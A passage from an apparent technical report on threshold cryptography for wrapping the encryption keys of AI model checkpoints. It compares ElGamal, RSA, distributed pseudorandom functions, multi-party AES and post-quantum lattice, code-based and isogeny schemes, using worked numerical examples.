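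None of this produces the safe primes that Shoup's proof requires. *Tiresias*, by Friedman, Marmor and colleagues, calls it infeasible to generate safe primes jointly and notes that nobody has implemented the one protocol for doing so. In *Practical Threshold RSA Signatures Without a Trusted Dealer*, Damgård and Koprowski avoided safe primes, but they needed a new, untested assumption to guarantee that false replies are caught. *Tiresias* removes that assumption for threshold Paillier and says the same proof works for threshold RSA. A company can therefore avoid both the dealer and the safe primes, but this requires much newer mathematics than ElGamal does.

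### Comparison with ElGamal

The sizes in the table are estimates for 128-bit security, which requires a 256-bit elliptic curve for ElGamal and a 3,072-bit modulus for RSA and Paillier.

| | ElGamal with TDH2 | RSA with OAEP | Paillier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapped 32-byte data key | 180 bytes | 384 bytes | 768 bytes |
| Holder's reply with proof | 100 bytes | 820 bytes | 1,600 bytes |
| Can holders recognize a disguised ciphertext? | yes | only if the sender signs | only if the sender signs |
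| Creating a key without a dealer | under a second | seconds to minutes | seconds to minutes |

RSA's speed advantage is mainly in encryption. Damgård and Jurik count 17 multiplications to encrypt with RSA and about 9,200 with ElGamal modulo a prime of the same length. Decryption takes about 4,600 with either, and about 9,200 with Paillier, whose numbers are twice as long. Key-share holders can't speed up RSA decryption by working modulo each prime separately, as an ordinary key owner can, because they don't know the primes.

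Threshold Paillier can still be fast. Friedman and colleagues measured about 50 decryptions per second with 100 parties and 3.6 with 1,000, using a method that checks many replies in one batch.

ElGamal is preferable mainly because the key holders can check a ciphertext before using their shares and can create the key themselves with a simple protocol. Size and speed hardly matter for a 32-byte data key. A company should choose RSA mainly when it can't change the software that wraps its data keys. In that case, it should also have the software's output signed. A large quantum computer would break RSA, Paillier and ElGamal.

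### RSA in NIST's threshold call

For threshold RSA decryption, Brandão and Peralta require only the basic decryption operation, without padding, and a modulus of at least 3,072 bits. Teams may add OAEP padding. They may also submit a standalone protocol for generating an RSA modulus.

No team appears to have proposed threshold RSA decryption in response to NIST's call. Of the 60 previews on NIST's list, only two are in the category that includes it. THQC decrypts ciphertexts from HQC, a quantum-resistant scheme, and Holocron's entry describes public-key encryption using fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data. Burkhardt and colleagues' protocol was the subject of a talk at NIST's 2026 workshop, but it isn't among the previews. Only teams that took part in the preview phase may make a full submission, and the last of that phase's three rounds ended in October, so the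 call is unlikely to produce a reference design for threshold RSA decryption.

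## Wrapping bulk-data keys with shared symmetric keys

Unlike ElGamal, RSA and Paillier keys, a 256-bit symmetric key would probably resist attack by a quantum computer. But such a key is hard to use without reassembling it, because symmetric ciphers like AES lack the algebraic structure that lets each holder apply a share separately. The holders can either compute AES jointly or replace it with a function designed for sharing.

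### Why the weights should bypass the holders

AES works on 16-byte blocks, so a 2 TB checkpoint has 1.25 × 10¹¹ blocks. *Symphony* (Morita, Pohle and colleagues, 2026) reports that three servers on a fast local network can jointly encrypt 42,799 blocks per second. At that rate, encrypting the checkpoint would take about 34 days, and the servers would exchange at least 50 TB of data. One ordinary machine would need about six minutes, based on the decryption speed measured for CryptoTensors.

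The 34 days would add no protection, because the loader has to end up with readable weights anyway. The holders should therefore produce or unwrap only the 32-byte data keys and leave the bulk decryption to the loader.

### A function that takes three holders to compute

A pseudorandom function turns an input and a secret key into an output that looks random to anyone without the key. Naor, Pinkas and Reingold (1999), in *Distributed Pseudo-random Functions and KDCs*, divide such a function among n servers so that any k of them can compute it and k − 1 learn nothing about new outputs. The servers don't need to talk to one another. One use they describe is the long-term storage of encrypted files, which for a checkpoint works like this:

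1. The training cluster encrypts the weight file under a random data key and hashes the ciphertext.
2. It sends the hash and a readable release policy to three holders, who return what it needs to compute the function's output for that input.
3. It masks the data key with the output by exclusive-or, stores the masked key and the policy next to the file, and deletes the data key and the output.
4. To load the model, the loader sends the same hash and policy to any three holders, computes the same output and removes the mask.

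If an intruder edits the policy to get a request approved, the function's output changes and doesn't unmask the data key. The holders can therefore trust the policy they read without checking a proof like the one in TDH2. Naor and colleagues also advise using part of the output as an authentication key, since an exclusive-or mask alone doesn't reveal tampering.

### Copying keys among groups of holders

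The simplest version adds up the outputs of several ordinary pseudorandom functions. A 2-of-3 scheme uses three keys, and each holder lacks a different one. Suppose the three functions give 40, 71 and 8 for some checkpoint, which add up to 22 modulo 97. Holder 1 can compute the 71 and the 8 but not the 40, so every total looks equally likely to that holder. Either of the other holders can supply the 40.

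A k-of-n arrangement works like Shamir's padlocks, with one key that each group of k − 1 holders lacks, and the number of keys grows just as quickly:

| Arrangement | Keys in total | Keys per holder |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 10 | 6 |
| 10-of-19 | 92,378 | 48,620 |
| 15-of-29 | 77,558,760 | 40,116,600 |
| 4-of-50 | 19,600 | 18,424 |

(For 4-of-50, Naor and colleagues report 4,606 keys per holder, a quarter of what their formula gives.) Micali and Sidney showed that no scheme of this type can work with fewer keys.

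With five holders, each stores only 192 bytes of keys. The method needs only a keyed hash, so it should resist quantum computers. It also works for other access structures. For example, the rule that required a security officer among any three holders would take eight keys.

Five holders can set this up without a dealer. For each key, one of its three holders generates it and sends it to the other two, who compare hashes to check that they received the same key. If two holders are corrupt, the three honest holders generate and keep the one key that the corrupt pair lacks.

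Naor and colleagues knew of no way to refresh the keys without changing the function, so when a holder leaves, the company has to create new keys and wrap every data key again.

### Raising a hash to a shared exponent

The discrete-logarithm version needs only one share per holder. Each holder hashes the input to a group element and raises it to the power of their Shamir share, as in threshold ElGamal. If a checkpoint's description hashes to 216, the output is again 164. The holders can refresh their shares, and they can prove their answers correct as before.

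With ElGamal, the training cluster could compute 164 from the public key because it had chosen the exponent that produced 216. Here nobody knows that exponent, so wrapping a key takes three holders, as unwrapping does. The need for holders depends on how the software maps a description into the group. If it computed a number from the description and raised 16 to that power, anyone could raise the public key, 25, to the same power and get the output without any holder's help.

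Each holder must also compute the hash itself, because the function is only known to look random for random inputs. A holder that accepts any group element from the combiner is also open to the disguise attack on ElGamal, in which 278 replaced 216.

### Perfect secrecy for a limited number of keys

The security of Naor and colleagues' remaining version doesn't depend on any computational problem being hard. Each holder keeps several Shamir shares and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial in the input. For example, the polynomials 42 + 15x + 7x² and 10 + 6x + 5x² share the coefficients of the function 42 + 10h, where h is the input. Holder 1 has the shares 64 and 21, so for the input 3 it returns 64 + 21 × 3, or 30 modulo 97. Holders 3 and 5 return 78 and 11. Combining the three values with the usual Lagrange weights gives 14 × 30 + 23 × 78 + 61 × 11 = 2,885, or 72 modulo 97, which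 equals 42 + 10 × 3.

Someone who learns one output of this function knows nothing about the next, but two outputs reveal the whole line. If the function had 1,000 coefficients, an attacker could learn 999 outputs and still know nothing about any other, and each holder would store 32 KB. Most services would find a fixed limit on outputs awkward, but a company that wraps a few hundred data keys a year could accept one. It could set the limit at a million if each holder stored 32 MB.

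### DiSE

In 2018, researchers at Visa turned these functions into a complete encryption scheme called DiSE. To wrap the data key 35 using the discrete-logarithm version:

1. The training cluster draws a random number, say 60, and hashes it together with the 35. The result, say 88, is a commitment, which fixes the data key without revealing it.
2. The cluster sends 88 to holders 1, 3 and 5, who hash it to 216 and return 335, 93 and 216.
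3. The cluster combines the replies into 164 and hashes that into two masks, say 20 and 77.
4. It adds the masks to 35 and 60 modulo 97, which gives 55 and 40, and stores 88, 55 and 40.

To unwrap the key, the loader sends 88 to any three holders, computes 164 and the masks, and recovers 35 and 60. It then hashes those two numbers together and checks that the result is 88. A false reply or an altered ciphertext would fail this check.

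The commitment ties each output to one data key, so an outsider needs the help of three holders to wrap a key of their own, which public-key wrapping would not require.

*DiSE* (Agrawal, Mohassel and colleagues, 2019) reports that the version with copied keys can reach up to a million encryptions or decryptions per second, or a delay of less than a millisecond with up to 18 parties. *HiSE* (Dey, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version that withstands cheating holders reaches a few hundred operations per second at most, even on a local network. That is still enough to unwrap the 707 data keys of Qwen3-32B in a few seconds.

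Despite the reported speeds, Visa's published code for *DiSE* (2020) is a proof of concept, not meant for production. *Trustless Distributed Symmetric-key Encryption* (Le Mouël, Godon and colleagues, 2024) mentions later work that found flaws in DiSE's proposed implementations that could let cheating holders cause a wrong decryption. It corrects for these flaws and replaces the dealer with a distributed setup, which takes moderately longer but leaves encryption and decryption as fast as before. The setup stops if anyone misbehaves, but it doesn't identify the culprit. *EQuADiSE* (Sinha, Patranabis and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) presents a version that should resist quantum computers and reports higher throughput than earlier versions.

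### When a request to wrap is really a request to unwrap

A training cluster may save a checkpoint every few hours, and with DiSE three holders must take part in wrapping each checkpoint's key. People with smartcards won't tolerate such frequent requests, so the holders would have to be servers that approve wrapping automatically and require a person's approval only for unwrapping.

But both requests are for the same output. An intruder on the training cluster can take the 88 from an old checkpoint, present it as the commitment for a new one, and receive 164. The servers therefore have to record every commitment they receive and refuse to answer automatically when one is repeated. Even then, if the cluster first sent 88 only to holders 1, 3 and 5, an intruder who had corrupted holder 1 could get the missing replies from holders 2 and 4. Sending each new commitment to all five holders prevents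 this.

Public-key wrapping avoids the problem because the cluster never needs anything from the holders. For a company whose holders are people, this probably matters more than any difference in speed.

Sharma and Srivastava go further and hide the function's input from the holders. This protects users' privacy in a lookup service, but holders of a weight key need to know which checkpoint they are releasing.

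### Many data keys in one exchange

DiSE's successors reduce the number of requests. In ATSE, from 2021, a client commits to a large batch of records and contacts the servers once to encrypt them all, but decrypting still takes one exchange per record. HiSE, by Dey and colleagues, arranges the records as the leaves of a binary tree. The key for any branch decrypts every record below it and no others. To decrypt records 3 to 8 of eight, a client needs two branch keys, one for records 3 and 4 and one for 5 to 8.

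HiSE decrypted more than 6,000 records per second on one server, 10 to 65 times the throughput of ATSE. It encrypted about 3,000 per second, which is slower than ATSE, and added roughly 500 bytes to each record. It also relies on elliptic-curve pairings, which a quantum computer would break.

Dey and colleagues consider a simpler design, in which one long-term key encrypts much of the data and the servers guard only that key. They reject it because any program that needs a single record would receive the key to all of them. This objection is weaker for model weights, because a loader usually needs the whole file, but it still applies to a key that covers several checkpoints.

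### Computing AES on shares

None of these schemes can unwrap a data key that is already wrapped with AES. To unwrap one, the holders have to run AES by multi-party computation, in which parties calculate a result from shared inputs without revealing them.

In Maestro, the AES part of Symphony, each bit of the key is the exclusive-or of three random-looking bits, and each of the three parties has two of them. The parties can take the exclusive-or of two shared bits without any messages. Multiplying two bits takes more work:

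1. Let both bits be 1, shared as 1, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 0. Their product is the exclusive-or of nine small products, one for each pair of pieces.
2. Each party has the pieces for three of the nine. Party 1 gets 1 from its three, and parties 2 and 3 get 0, so the total is 1.
3. Each party hides its result with a random bit, chosen so that the three random bits cancel out, and sends it to a neighbour. Everyone then has two pieces of the product, ready for the next step.

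AES-128 needs 5,120 such multiplications per block if the parties calculate everything this way. Morita and colleagues use shared lookup tables instead, which reduces the data sent from 5,120 bits to 3,200. Their three versions performed as follows on 100,000 blocks:

| Maestro version | Rounds of messages | Time | Blocks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total throughput | 30 | 2.34 s | 42,799 |
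| Fastest after preparation | 20, plus 2 in advance | 2.24 s, plus 0.23 s in advance | 40,533 |
| Fewest rounds | 10, plus 2 in advance | 3.65 s, plus 0.84 s in advance | 22,280 |

In Maestro, any two parties can reconstruct the key, but using it jointly takes all three, because the protocol stops if one fails to respond. Maestro therefore keeps the key as secret as a 2-of-3 split would, but a single party can interrupt its use, as in a 3-of-3 split.

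In *MiniMPC*, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026) aim for secrecy even if all parties but one are corrupt, and plan to test groups of up to 32 parties. Their protocol uses garbled circuits, in which one party encrypts a table for each logical step and another evaluates the tables. A cheating party could normally spoil one row of a table and learn something about the inputs from whether the evaluation fails. MiniMPC prevents this by shuffling the rows into an order that neither party knows. The protocol has no measured running times yet. In January workshop slides, also titled *MiniMPC*, Wang (2026) put the implementation at 40% complete and the benchmarks at 0%.

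NIST also lists Threshcon, a threshold proposal for Ascon, which is NIST's cipher for small devices. Schwarz, Pohle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Efficient Multi-Party Threshold Ascon*, study threshold Ascon for groups in which fewer than a third of the parties are corrupt. One round of Ascon needs 320 multiplications of single bits, and they pack several bits into each shared number to send fewer messages. They give no running times. Ascon's encryption standard uses a 128-bit key, which would fall short of RAND's benchmark of 256-bit strength for stored weights.

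### When standard AES is worth the cost

The interchangeability that Brandão and Peralta require of key generation also applies to AES. Any standard device that has the whole wrapping key can unwrap a key that three holders wrapped by running AES jointly, and the holders can jointly unwrap a key that such a device wrapped.

The time needed to wrap a key depends mostly on the network. Standard AES key wrapping takes 24 AES operations for a 256-bit data key, each using the result of the one before. AES-256 has 14 internal rounds, so even the version of Maestro with the fewest messages would need about 336 rounds of communication. That would take about 17 seconds between continents, with round trips of 100 milliseconds, and about a tenth of a second inside one data centre. Wrapping the data key with AES-GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) takes only four AES operations, which can run in parallel, and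 would take about a second between continents.

Seventeen seconds is tolerable for a model that takes many minutes to load. The software's complexity is a better reason for caution, because Maestro's tests didn't yet cover parties that send malformed messages or none at all.

A company should accept this mainly when another party's hardware can only read AES-wrapped keys, or when a regulator requires a standard algorithm. Having keys already wrapped with AES is a weaker reason, because the company can unwrap them once and rewrap them under a new scheme. It should probably do that anyway, since whoever held the whole AES key may have kept a copy.

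### A design for one 2 TB checkpoint

AES-GCM encrypts a file by combining it with a stream of pseudorandom blocks numbered by a 32-bit counter. The numbers would repeat after about four billion blocks, so one encryption can cover at most 68.7 GB (just under 64 GiB). A 2 TB checkpoint must therefore be split into at least 30 pieces.

A single data key can encrypt all 30 pieces of the checkpoint, because AES-GCM's size limit applies to each combination of a key and a nonce, a number that marks one encryption. The pieces can use the nonces 1 to 30. No nonce may repeat under the same key, because a thief could then combine two pieces of ciphertext and cancel out the encryption. Each piece should also carry the checkpoint's name, the piece's number and the total number of pieces, which AES-GCM can authenticate, so that nobody can swap or drop pieces unnoticed.

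Smaller pieces are better because the loader can't tell whether a piece is genuine until it has read all of it. Splitting the file into 2,000 pieces of 1 GB would let the loader check it as it goes, and the number of requests to the holders needn't change.

The main design choice is how much each approval should unlock. The table assumes that the attacker controls the receiving machine and already has the encrypted files.

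| Design | Approvals per full load | What the attacker can take after one approval |
|---|---|---|
| One data key for all 30 pieces | 1 | the whole checkpoint |
| 30 data keys under one master key for the file | 1 | the whole checkpoint |
| 30 data keys, each wrapped by the holders | 30 | one piece, about 3.4% of the weights |
| Four data keys, one for each of four machines | 4 | a quarter of the weights |
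| The wrapping key itself | 1 | every checkpoint under that key |

Requiring a separate approval for each of the 30 pieces adds little security if a single loader needs them all. The holders will routinely approve all 30 requests, and an intruder on that loader only has to wait. If 100 machines each load the full model, three holders also have to answer a total of 9,000 requests, instead of 300 with one approval per machine.

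Separate keys do help when no machine needs the whole model. For example, a 2 TB model fits on four machines with eight 80 GB accelerators each. If each machine receives only the key to its own quarter, an intruder has to break into all four to get the complete model. But the company would have to re-encrypt the file whenever it changed how it divides the model among machines. For a model that loads through one machine, one data key per checkpoint and one approval per load are enough.

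## Threshold decryption that resists quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm, which solves both discrete logarithms and factoring. *Threshold Schemes from Isogeny Assumptions* points out that threshold schemes based on either problem would therefore fail. Splitting the private key among more holders wouldn't help, because the attacker could compute the key, 42, from the public key, 25, without any shares.

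| Building block | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|
| Additive and Shamir shares | none, secrecy stays perfect |
| AES-256 | the best known attack still takes about 2¹²⁸ steps |
| Hash-based checks on shares, functions with copied symmetric keys | no known attack |
| ElGamal, including TDH2 | reveals the private key |
| RSA and Paillier | reveals the private key |
| Feldman's published values | reveal the shared secret |
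| Pedersen's published values | still hide the secret, but false shares can pass the check |
| DiSE with discrete logarithms | one input and its output reveal the key |

### Why copies taken today matter

Nobody has built such a machine yet, but a thief can copy an encrypted checkpoint now, along with the 216 and the wrapped data key. Once a quantum computer finds 42, the thief can compute 216⁴² = 164 and decrypt the checkpoint. Signatures are less urgent, because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery.

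The danger depends on how long the weights stay sensitive. Most models will be obsolete in ten years, but one that its developer considered too dangerous to release might still do harm. An easy precaution is to store the wrapped data keys separately from the weight files, so that a thief who copies only the weight files has to break AES-256.

### Encrypting with small errors

Lattice encryption hides the private key behind small random errors. The method that Oded Regev published in 2005 works like this with the key 42, modulo 97:

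1. The key's owner picks random numbers, say 10, 33, 58 and 70, and multiplies each by 42. The results are 32, 28, 11 and 30.
2. The owner adds the errors 1, −1, 1 and −1 and publishes the pairs (10, 33), (33, 27), (58, 12) and (70, 29).
3. To encrypt one bit, a sender adds up a random selection of the pairs. The first and third give (68, 45). If the bit is 1, the sender also adds 48, about half of 97, to the second number, which makes the ciphertext (68, 93).
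4. The owner computes 93 − 42 × 68, which is 50 modulo 97. This is close to 48, so the bit is 1. A result close to 0 or 97 would mean 0.

Without the errors, anyone could divide 32 by 10 to get the key. A thief could still try all 97 keys in this example, but a real key consists of hundreds of numbers. Solving for those numbers step by step makes the errors grow until they obscure the answer. This problem, called learning with errors (LWE), amounts to finding the nearest point in a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions.

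NIST standardized ML-KEM, a lattice KEM derived from Kyber, in August 2024 (Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues, 2026, *CRYPTREC*). Its polynomials have 256 coefficients, so one ciphertext carries 256 bits, enough for a symmetric key.

### Why the holders must add noise

The key 42 has the same 3-of-5 shares as before. Holders 1, 3 and 5 can multiply 68 by their shares (64, 53 and 1) and return 84, 15 and 68. With the Lagrange weights 14, 23 and 61, the replies combine to 43, and 93 − 43 is 50.

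But these replies reveal the shares and the private key. The combiner can divide 84 by 68 to get holder 1's share, 64, and 43 by 68 to get the private key. With ElGamal, either step would require computing a discrete logarithm. A real lattice key has more unknown numbers, but each ciphertext also yields hundreds of equations, so a few decryptions would be enough to solve for them.

Each holder therefore adds random noise to the reply. This noise has to be much larger than the errors already in the ciphertext, because those errors depend on the secret key material. Suppose the holders want to hide whether the error is 0 or 2, and the total noise is equally likely to be any whole number from −10 to 10. An observer can then tell the two cases apart with an advantage of about 10%, and repeated decryptions make this easier. Reducing the advantage to 1 in 2⁶⁴ requires a modulus of at least 66 bits,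 whereas ML-KEM's modulus, 3,329, has 12 bits.

This method is called noise flooding. In *Simulation-Secure Threshold PKE from LWE with Polynomial Modulus*, Micciancio and Suhl trace its use in threshold encryption to work by Bendlin and Damgård in 2010. Noise flooding requires longer numbers, and also more of them in each key and ciphertext, because the lattice problem becomes easier when the modulus is huge compared with the original errors.

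Newer proofs need less noise. Some allow a little information to leak and show that it barely helps an attacker find the key, often with a limit on the number of decryptions. Using a moderate modulus, Micciancio and Suhl proved the stronger guarantee that an attacker could have simulated the holders' replies without knowing the key.

In *Proving Threshold Regev PKE from Adaptive Hint-MLWE*, Hwang, Katsumata and colleagues (2026) proved that Regev's method can combine a moderate modulus, a single reply from each holder and compatibility with chosen-ciphertext protection. Their proof holds even if the attacker sees partial decryptions of the ciphertext under attack.

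### Lagrange weights magnify the noise

Suppose holders 1, 3 and 5 add noise of only 1, −1 and 1 to their replies. The combiner multiplies the replies, including their noise, by the weights 14, 23 and 61, so the noise raises the result by 52, from 43 to 95. Since 93 − 95 = −2 is close to 0, the combiner reads the bit as 0 instead of 1. Holders 1, 2 and 3 have the small weights 3, −3 and 1, so noise of this size would shift their result by at most 7. But the company can't count on those three being available.

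One remedy is for the holders to apply the weights themselves before adding noise. Their weighted values are 12, 54 and 74. They also add masks that cancel out, say 20, 50 and 27, derived from keys that each pair of holders shares. With the noise, the replies are 33, 6 and 5. These add up to 44, and 93 − 44 is 49, so the bit is 1 again. However, the holders need to know who is taking part before they reply, and the masks make it hard to check any single reply.

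Another remedy is to share the key so that both the shares and the weights used to combine them stay small. Copying pieces of the key among groups of holders, as in Shamir's padlock example, achieves this but requires too many pieces when there are many holders. More compact methods exist for a few dozen holders.

The size of the replies is a separate problem. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) note in *Pilvi* that this size grows with the number of holders in existing lattice schemes, and in some cases exponentially with the threshold. They propose a scheme with smaller replies.

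When a threshold signature scheme uses flooding without avoiding the large weights, a lattice signature grows from 3.3 KB to about 17 KB and standard software can't verify it, according to Kao (2026) in *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG*.

### The hidden check in ML-KEM

Regev's method needs another layer of protection because an attacker can find the key by learning only whether altered ciphertexts decrypt to 0 or 1. In the example, the attacker raises the 93 step by step. Adding 22 still gives a 1, but adding 23 gives a 0. The largest result that decrypts to 1 is 72, so the original result must have been 50. The attacker then calculates the key, working modulo 97, as (93 − 50) ÷ 68 = 42.

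ML-KEM prevents this with the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform. The sender derives all the random choices in the encryption from a hash of the message. The recipient decrypts the message, hashes it to get the same choices, encrypts it again and compares the result with the received ciphertext. If they differ, the recipient returns a useless random key.

When several parties share the private key, the combiner mustn't see the message before this check, or it could run the attack itself. So the holders must compute the hash and the new encryption jointly. Hash functions are slow to compute that way, as with RSA's padding. Slides by Lapiha (2026) for NIST's January workshop list three earlier approaches: multi-party computation, zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement is true without revealing why) and fully homomorphic encryption.

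With homomorphic encryption, the company publishes the ML-KEM private key in encrypted form, and each holder has a share of the key that decrypts it. Anyone can then run the whole ML-KEM decryption, including the hash and the comparison, without seeing the values. The holders jointly decrypt only the result.

Stehlé's *Threshold FHE from CKKS and Applications* (2026) gives times of under 0.1 seconds for AES-128 and under a second for Dilithium, a lattice signature scheme, but none for ML-KEM. The joint decryption at the end has the noise problem again. Zyskind, Zarchy and colleagues write in *High-Throughput Universally Composable Threshold FHE Decryption* that all existing protocols for that step rely on flooding, and they propose one that doesn't.

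### Amber

Amber is a lattice KEM designed for threshold use, so it doesn't accept ML-KEM ciphertexts. Boudgoust, del Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Amber*, avoid the joint hash by using identity-based encryption, in which a sender can encrypt to any label and the holders can derive a separate decryption key for each one:

1. The training cluster creates a signature key pair for this ciphertext only. The public half serves as the label.
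2. The cluster encrypts to that label and signs the ciphertext.
3. The holders check the signature and jointly derive the decryption key for that label, which takes three rounds of messages.
4. The combiner decrypts, encrypts again and compares. It can do this openly, because the derived key works for only one label.

An intruder who alters the ciphertext invalidates its signature. If the intruder signs the altered ciphertext with a new key, the label changes, and the decryption key for the new label can't decrypt the original ciphertext.

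Amber has two variants. One uses Shamir shares with cancelling masks and supports more than 1,000 holders, but can't easily show who sent a false reply. The other uses small shares and supports up to 64 holders. It identifies cheaters, and the remaining holders start again without them, so it seems the better choice for a group of five.

Both variants limit the number of decryptions. In another January talk, Lapiha (2026) put the limits at 2⁴⁶ for Shamir shares and 2²⁵ for small shares. At 1,000 decryptions a day, reaching even the lower limit would take 92 years.

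The January version of Amber relies on a dealer and a network that delivers every message on time. Amber has no open-source implementation yet, and two patent families owned by PQShield may cover it.

### Adamas and Holocron

NIST lists Adamas as a threshold decryption scheme for lattice-based encryption. It is in the category for schemes that NIST hasn't standardized, so a company would probably need new software to wrap its data keys with it.

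Holocron is in the category for NIST's own encryption schemes, so it presumably runs standard ML-KEM decryption under homomorphic encryption, as described above. If so, any product that supports ML-KEM could wrap the data keys, and only the holders would need special software. The team has declared that patents may apply.

### THQC

THQC decrypts ciphertexts from HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes. NIST selected HQC as a backup in case someone breaks ML-KEM. An HQC key owner recovers a message with errors, then removes them with two codes, Reed–Muller and Reed–Solomon. The errors depend on the private key, so the holders of the key shares have to correct them before anyone sees the message.

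*Constant-Round Secure Distributed Decoding and HQC Threshold Decryption* (Giorgi, Laguillaumie and colleagues, 2026) presents the first dedicated protocol for HQC threshold decryption. The key holders decode the Reed–Muller code by computing majority votes on shared bits, and the Reed–Solomon code by solving equations between shared polynomials. The result is always correct, and the protocol leaks nothing about the key. HQC's full KEM also re-encrypts and hashes, so a threshold version has to handle those steps too.

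### Kea

Kea relies on isogenies, the maps between elliptic curves that *PIVOT* also uses. *PQarrots* (Aardal, Atapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps the structure of ElGamal but replaces exponentiation with an operation that applies a secret number to a curve. Curves can't be combined the way ElGamal replies are multiplied together, so the holders have to work in turn. Holder 1 applies a weighted share and passes the new curve to holder 3, who does the same and passes the result to holder 5.

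Each holder also proves that the step was correct, so the work grows with the square of the threshold. For three holders, the team estimates 0.25 seconds at the smallest size, 1.2 seconds at the middle size and 8.7 seconds at the largest. These delays are tolerable, as they are with jointly computed AES.

The security of such schemes is in doubt because Kuperberg's algorithm lets a quantum computer attack them faster than by brute force, though far more slowly than Shor's algorithm breaks ElGamal. Estimates of the work needed to break the smallest size range from just over 2⁶⁰ basic quantum operations to more than 2⁸⁰, so the team calls its three sizes "optimist", "prudent" and "pessimist".

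The table compares sizes in bytes, with ordinary ML-KEM for reference. The HQC figures come from Quarkslab's *HQC*.

| | Public key | Ciphertext | How the holders decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 800 | 768 | one key owner |
| Amber, Shamir shares | 6,688 | 28,544 | three rounds |
| Amber, small shares | 7,456 | 29,056 | three rounds |
| HQC-128 | 2,249 | 4,497 | fixed number of rounds |
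| Kea, smallest | 64 | 345 | in turn |
| Kea, largest | 256 | 1,307 | in turn |

Amber's ciphertext is 37 times as long as ML-KEM's, but at 29 KB it is still negligible beside a 2 TB checkpoint. Size should matter less than how much a company trusts the underlying problem and whether its existing products can wrap the keys.

NIST originally expected full submissions in October 2026, according to *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026). That month it was still hearing the last of 24 preview talks, and the new deadline was unconfirmed, so a company can't count on having a standard from this process soon.

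### Creating a lattice key without a dealer

Holders can add lattice keys together much as they can ElGamal keys. Suppose three holders pick the secrets 10, 20 and 12, which add up to 42. Each holder multiplies their secret by the public number 10, adds an error (1, 1 and −1, respectively) and publishes the result modulo 97. The results are 4, 7 and 22, which add up to 33, matching the first published pair, (10, 33).

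The errors are difficult to check. If holder 3 adds 40 instead of −1, the published value becomes 63, which looks as plausible as 22, but many ciphertexts made with that pair will decrypt incorrectly. Each holder therefore has to prove that their errors are small without revealing them. In schemes like ML-KEM, the secrets must be small as well.

Kao says that generating small, verifiable shares in a distributed way is an open problem for threshold signatures of this type. Boudgoust and colleagues think recent protocols could be adapted to Amber. TORTL is meant to cover lattice keys.

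Kea has its own protocol, Kakapo. Aardal and colleagues estimate that five holders with a threshold of three would need half a minute to run it at the smallest size and 19 minutes at the largest. Also producing the values needed to identify cheaters during decryption would raise these times to about 3 minutes and 6.5 hours.

### New attacks in late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices that an internal version of its Claude model had found. The attack exploits the polynomial structure that makes ML-KEM efficient. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *KI und Kryptografie*, it solves variants of the problems behind ML-KEM in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows far more slowly than exponentially as the polynomials get longer.

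ML-KEM remains secure in practice. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a review panel estimated the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, even at the lowest security level. The panel found no improvement for ordinary computers or against less structured lattices. It expects researchers to make the attack more efficient, but whether it could ever become practical is unknown. Amber shares this risk because it also relies on a structured lattice problem, but HQC and Kea don't.

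In a second disclosure, on December 2, US agencies said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptographic systems already in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed three days later that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses. The companies won't publish the methods and plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

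BagheeraAltered (2026) writes in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* that the labs haven't named the affected algorithms or said whether an attack needs a quantum computer. They say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. Google's Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 signing keys in March 2027. This doesn't prove that P-256 is weak, but a company that wraps its data keys with ElGamal on that curve can no longer assume that they will stay safe until quantum computers arrive.

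### What a company can use now

A company can already get quantum resistance by combining Shamir shares with ordinary ML-KEM, if it accepts that the loader will reassemble a key:

1. Each of five holders creates an ML-KEM key pair and gives the training cluster the public key.
2. For each checkpoint, the cluster splits the data key 3-of-5. It uses ML-KEM to deliver a fresh AES key to each holder and encrypts that holder's share with it. AES-GCM also authenticates the checkpoint's name, so nobody can pass off the share as part of another model's key.
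3. The cluster stores the five encrypted shares and deletes the data key and the unencrypted shares.
4. To load the model, three holders approve the request, decrypt their shares and encrypt them again to a fresh ML-KEM key from the attested loader.
5. The loader combines the shares into the data key.

At ML-KEM's highest security level, this takes about 8 KB per checkpoint. The shares sit in storage and the holders keep only their private keys, so they don't have to look after new shares for every version. Reassembly reveals only one data key, which the loader needs anyway, and not a long-lived wrapping key.

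The company loses the ability to make stolen shares useless. With threshold ElGamal, shares from before and after a refresh don't combine. In this scheme, a thief who has copied the encrypted shares can steal one holder's private key each year and decrypt the checkpoint after the third theft, even if the holders have replaced their keys in the meantime. When a holder leaves, the company also has to transfer that holder's share of every stored checkpoint.

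A hybrid design adds threshold ElGamal. The cluster splits and encrypts a random number instead of the data key, and separately produces the ElGamal value 164 with TDH2. It then hashes the number, that value and both ciphertexts into a key that wraps the data key, so an attacker has to obtain both the number and the ElGamal value. Web browsers already use similar hybrids. Martin reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network, usually alongside an older algorithm.

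| | Can the cluster wrap keys alone? | What does the loader reassemble? | Does refreshing shares help? | Quantum-resistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold ElGamal | yes | nothing | yes | no |
| Data key in ML-KEM-encrypted shares | yes | the data key | no | yes |
| Hybrid of the two | yes | the random number | yes, while ElGamal holds | yes |
| Function with copied symmetric keys | no, three holders must help | nothing | no | yes |

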